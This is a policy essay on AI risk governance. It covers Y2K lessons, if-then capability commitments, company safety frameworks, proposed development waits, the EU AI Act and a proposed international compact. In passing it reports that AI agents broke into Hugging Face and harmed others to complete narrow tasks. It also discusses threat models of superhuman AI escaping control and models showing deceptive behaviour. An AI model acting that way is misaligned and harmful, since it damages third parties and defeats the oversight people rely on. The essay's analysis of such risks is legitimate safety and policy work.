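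By the end of August, the company had changed some of its practices and was planning an independent review with METR. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier reports on its models, but knowing about them had not prevented the incidents. Similarly, IT managers knew about the date fault, but little repair work was done until their directors had a reason to pay for it.

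Outside pressure followed more slowly. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to improve their own safeguards.

The warnings did not visibly slow development. Both companies released more capable models that autumn, and the forecasters who revised their dates in November did so because progress had sped up. Companies were more willing to change how they tested models, a relatively small burden, than to give up months of progress.

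### Competing lessons from the year 2000

The forum discussion *Y2K* began with a post that presented the year 2000 repairs as successful practice for AI alignment and as "history that we should wish to repeat". The best argument for this view is that the repairs did not require everyone to agree on how bad the failures would be. A minority warned early, auditors and customers later made delay expensive, and tools that early starters had paid for helped many late starters finish in time. If one AI company found a dependable method of alignment, the others might be able to adopt it even faster.

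A participant in the same discussion noted that companies could deal with the year 2000 problem, acid rain and ozone depletion by making a one-time investment at some point over several years. The participant did not apply this to AI, but AI developers have to align each new model, and the next may be harder to align than the last. The precedent is therefore more useful for organising the work than for predicting that it will succeed.

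Loeb worries that talk of extinction and mass surveillance distracts people from duller dangers, and asks which of today's "seemingly innocuous technical standards" will cause trouble in thirty years. The two-digit year was one such standard, and it became dangerous as computers spread through power grids, banks and telephone networks. President Clinton warned in a 1998 directive that automating and linking such systems was creating new vulnerabilities. People who never used a computer still depended on computers, and people who refuse to use AI may soon depend on it too.

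This view does not depend on any forecast of superhuman AI, and its remedies would be useful even if progress stopped tomorrow. But they would not make a misaligned system safe, so the view is a weak argument for ignoring loss of control. The two dangers also add to each other, because if hospitals and power companies can't work without an AI system, the authorities will find it much harder to switch that system off when it misbehaves.

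The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a single date to prepare for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that new capabilities matter only as people find uses for them and organisations adopt those uses, which takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. If AI spreads the same way, people will see most harms while they are still small and can correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure, and they fear that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would concentrate power and leave everyone less safe.

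Their argument resembles fix on failure, which served most small firms well in 2000. It is also a good reply to anyone who treats a forecast of capability as a forecast of economic upheaval. But slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers less protection against harm that starts inside an AI company, because the company can use its own system as soon as it is finished. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to wait for anyone to adopt them either. Much therefore depends on whether AI would have to spread through the economy before it could cause the most serious harms, or whether those harms could start in a laboratory.

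Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe the decisive failure would start in a laboratory. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers usually learn from mistakes, but that nobody would get a second chance after losing control of a superhuman AI. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which has to work where nobody can reach it, however well it performed on the ground. Researchers can't observe how a model would behave if it could escape while it is still too weak to do so. Fix on failure would be useless after a loss of control, because nobody would be left who could make the repair.

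Some evidence counts against this bleak view. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most models at the time were fairly well aligned, although he was very worried about future ones. The failures of 2026 were also recoverable, and developers learned from them. There may be many more such failures before an unrecoverable one if capabilities grow steadily, but few or none if capabilities jump, as the AI Futures Project expects once AI takes over AI research.

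The possibility of an unrecoverable failure could justify almost any precaution if its probability were ignored, so the probability matters. But even a small risk can add up over successive generations of models. If each generation has an independent 1 per cent chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one in 20 generations is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰).

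## Attempts to give AI risk dates and triggers

Nobody knows when an AI system will first be capable of an unrecoverable failure, so we can't work backwards from that date to set a deadline. Developers can still promise what they will do when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Legislators can require them to wait between models or, as the European Union has done, put calendar dates into law.

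### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution once a stated capability or warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), using the example of AI giving advice on weapons.

In Karnofsky's example, a model could guide someone with no relevant expertise through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He pictures a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and suggests setting the threshold at a chance of success above 10 per cent.

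Directly testing whether a model can help people build weapons would mean letting them build weapons, so developers use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks could hardly replace an expert adviser, but one that passes may still be harmless, so the developer then has to run slower and more expensive tests or assume the model is dangerous.

If the model has the capability, the developer must make sure that determined users can't get the advice out of it and that terrorists can't steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't do both must not release or even store the model. In practice, it would have to pause development as its models approached the threshold.

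People who disagree about when an AI model will have a dangerous capability can still support the same promise to add safeguards if that happens. Those who expect such a model soon also expect the safeguards soon, while anyone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little more than tests. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six capabilities that might warrant this kind of promise.

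Safeguards take time to build, so the developer has to start before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose the work takes six months and models' scores on a relevant test double every three months. Scores will double twice during the work, so the developer has to start when the score is a quarter of the dangerous level. If scores double every month and a half, the developer has to start at a sixteenth of that level, when the danger will look remote to almost everyone.

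### A trigger that fired

In May 2025 Anthropic applied a commitment of this kind to its model Claude Opus 4. The company's policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. In one test, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet to help them plan, while others also had the model. The plans made with the model scored about two and a half times as high.

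Anthropic switched on the protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. Programs checked conversations for dangerous requests and blocked them. Limits on how much data could leave the computers holding the weights would slow down a thief. The company had been building these safeguards for some time, so they were ready when the trigger was met. That month it also narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights.

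A trigger for loss of control would have no comparable safeguard ready. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. If such a trigger were met, the developer could only stop and look for a fix.

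### How companies have changed their promises

In mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would write one. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They may change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Other changes loosened companies' commitments. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Karnofsky had suggested such escape clauses so that careful developers would not fall behind careless ones. But if five companies have such clauses, one careless release could free the other four from their promises.

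In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models whenever it could not show that its protections were adequate. Its new policy committed it to publishing more about risks and matching its rivals' safety efforts. The company would delay development only if it was ahead of its rivals and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. It argued that stopping would not help if others carried on. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 against expecting voluntary promises to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities.

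### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but named no date or threshold for doing so. Developing the tools before setting a date is sensible, since ARPANET's managers also waited for working software before they set their date.

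In a statement quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI supported the letter and said that "at some point in the future" progress might be so fast that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI did not specify there who would decide when that point had come. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had paused some of the company's training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

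In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree to limit the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

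Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models are better to study, and he thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

In November he outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them. Developers at or near the frontier would have to:

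1. assess the risks whenever they start to train a model or use it internally, as well as before release
2. accept tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both training and release
3. admit embedded evaluators
4. wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one
5. stop training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

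Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and it may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. The release pause comes closest to a working if-then commitment, because the product must wait until the safeguard is ready.

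Competition probably explains why the company's own wait is so much shorter than the one it wants the law to require. If a developer is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival and the rival doesn't wait, a 14-day wait shortens the developer's lead by at most about a sixth, and a 60-day wait by up to two-thirds. If the law makes both wait, the gap between them need not change.

Neither wait would delay superintelligence by a year. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated both waits using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is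 willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if superintelligence were six model generations away, as he optimistically assumes, six full waits would add only 84 days. These figures depend on uncertain models of progress, but the true delay from a 60-day wait would have to be about three times the estimate to reach the year Amodei hoped for.

### The Manchester Compact

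On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement to keep people in control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". This would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, with a fourth principle on beneficial use, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

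The British presidency gives negotiators little time and a target date for signing an agreement, but no date for making any system safe. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. Britain intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prolonged talks may therefore delay that law too.

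The compact could start weak and become stricter, as the ozone treaty did. But that treaty had numerical limits from the start, and the four principles would need similar detail before anyone could say a country had broken them.

### What happened to the EU's dates

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is the best test so far of fixed dates for AI. It introduced its rules in stages:

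| Rules | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Applied on time |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Applied on time |
| Power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Not postponed |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

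The duties for general-purpose models matter most for advanced AI. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model must normally test for and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The high-risk rules were delayed mainly because companies didn't yet know how to comply. European standards bodies were supposed to turn the law's general requirements into technical specifications but fell well behind schedule. Many governments had also missed the deadline for appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies lobbied for a delay, and the European Commission wanted to reduce the burden on European industry.

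In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the 2026 date with a trigger. The rules for high-risk uses would have applied six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The EU's governments and Parliament preferred a fixed date that companies could plan for, and in 2026 they agreed on 2 December 2027. The extension applied to all companies, including those that had already spent money preparing for the 2026 date.

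Late guidance did not always lead to a postponement. The Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models more than two months late, three weeks before the duties began, and the duties still began on schedule. But those duties mainly affected a few large developers, several of which already had similar frameworks, whereas the high-risk rules affected thousands of companies, many with no experience of such work. The AI Act is therefore weak evidence that a deadline alone makes organisations ready.

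### Who can move the line, and who can see it

These proposals give different people control over the date or threshold, and they differ in how easily an outsider could detect a breach:

| Proposal | Who can change it | Can outsiders check? | What a defector gains | Is a safeguard ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company | Partly, from its reports | An earlier release | For some misuse, not for loss of control |
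| Employees' letter | Nothing to change yet | Nothing to check yet | Nothing yet | It asks for the tools |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Yes, if evaluators see enough | Up to two weeks per model | No, only more time |
| Amodei's proposed law | Congress or a regulator | Yes, if evaluators see enough | Two to three months per model, less any penalty | No, only more time for loss of control |
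| Manchester Compact | The governments that join | Depends on the independent checks | Ground on those that comply | Not specified |
| AI Act duties for large models | EU legislators, and the Commission for the training threshold | Partly, from documents and incident reports | Lower costs, less any fine | For some misuse, not for loss of control |

A waiting period is easier to check than a capability threshold. Access records can show whether researchers used a model during the first 60 days, whereas a capability test can miss things the model can do. Evaluators would still have to judge what the work was for, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may count as safety research and also make the next model more useful.

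Fines may not outweigh what a company gains by breaking the rules. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, that is at most $1.5 billion, and a few months' lead over its rivals could be worth more. Amodei proposes a power to block releases, which would remove the gain.

### Objections and replies

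David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford testers and lawyers that small competitors can't. Scientific American reported similar suspicions earlier in 2026, when Anthropic called for a pause days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public.

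Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of the charge. It would also leave them liable for harm they cause through carelessness and let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Anthropic's draft bill in October, however, would have overridden some state laws. A commercial motive is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose the thresholds, but it doesn't make a rule bad. DuPont, for example, expected to profit from limits on CFCs that protected everyone.

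*AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Sacks had given a different answer in September, when he told Amodei to slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that safety was the companies' responsibility. Anthropic has since taken a six-week delay on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A longer delay by one company would mostly hand the lead to a rival. Without the government's help, some agreements between rivals could also break competition law. Congress eased that worry for companies sharing information before 2000.

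Johnson opposed a moratorium partly because of China. Amodei replies that the United States can restrict exports of advanced chips to China and has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

That reply works for a short delay. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If a 60-day wait delays American companies by 126 days in total, they would keep about two months of a six-month lead. A delay of a year or two would use up even a 12-month lead, so it would need Chinese participation or much tighter limits on China's supply of chips. The American and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but much less than an agreement to limit training.

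American politics may settle the matter first. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members of the new Congress want stricter rules, but that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

Sacks also objected that legislators could set the threshold in the wrong place. Anthropic's October draft classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system, the same figure as in the AI Act. He said this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that a fixed number becomes outdated. A start-up that trains a model with 10²⁴ calculations this year and triples the amount every year will pass the threshold in just over two years, by which time its models may be far behind the leaders. A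 regulator could raise the number, as the Commission can under the AI Act, or define the frontier by comparison with the most capable models.

People can also keep moving a threshold so that it never takes effect. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment someone might have written in 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since met that condition, and development continued. Amodei's view of 2023 suggests the reply that a pause would have come when models were too weak to do much harm and too simple to teach researchers much. That may be true, but a developer under commercial pressure can make a similar argument about any threshold it is about to cross.

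The right threshold for delaying a release depends on whose losses count. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $1 billion and releasing a dangerous model would cause $100 billion of harm, of which the developer would pay $5 billion. The developer should delay if it counts all the harm and the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 per cent, but if it counted only its own losses, it would delay only if that chance exceeded 20 per cent.
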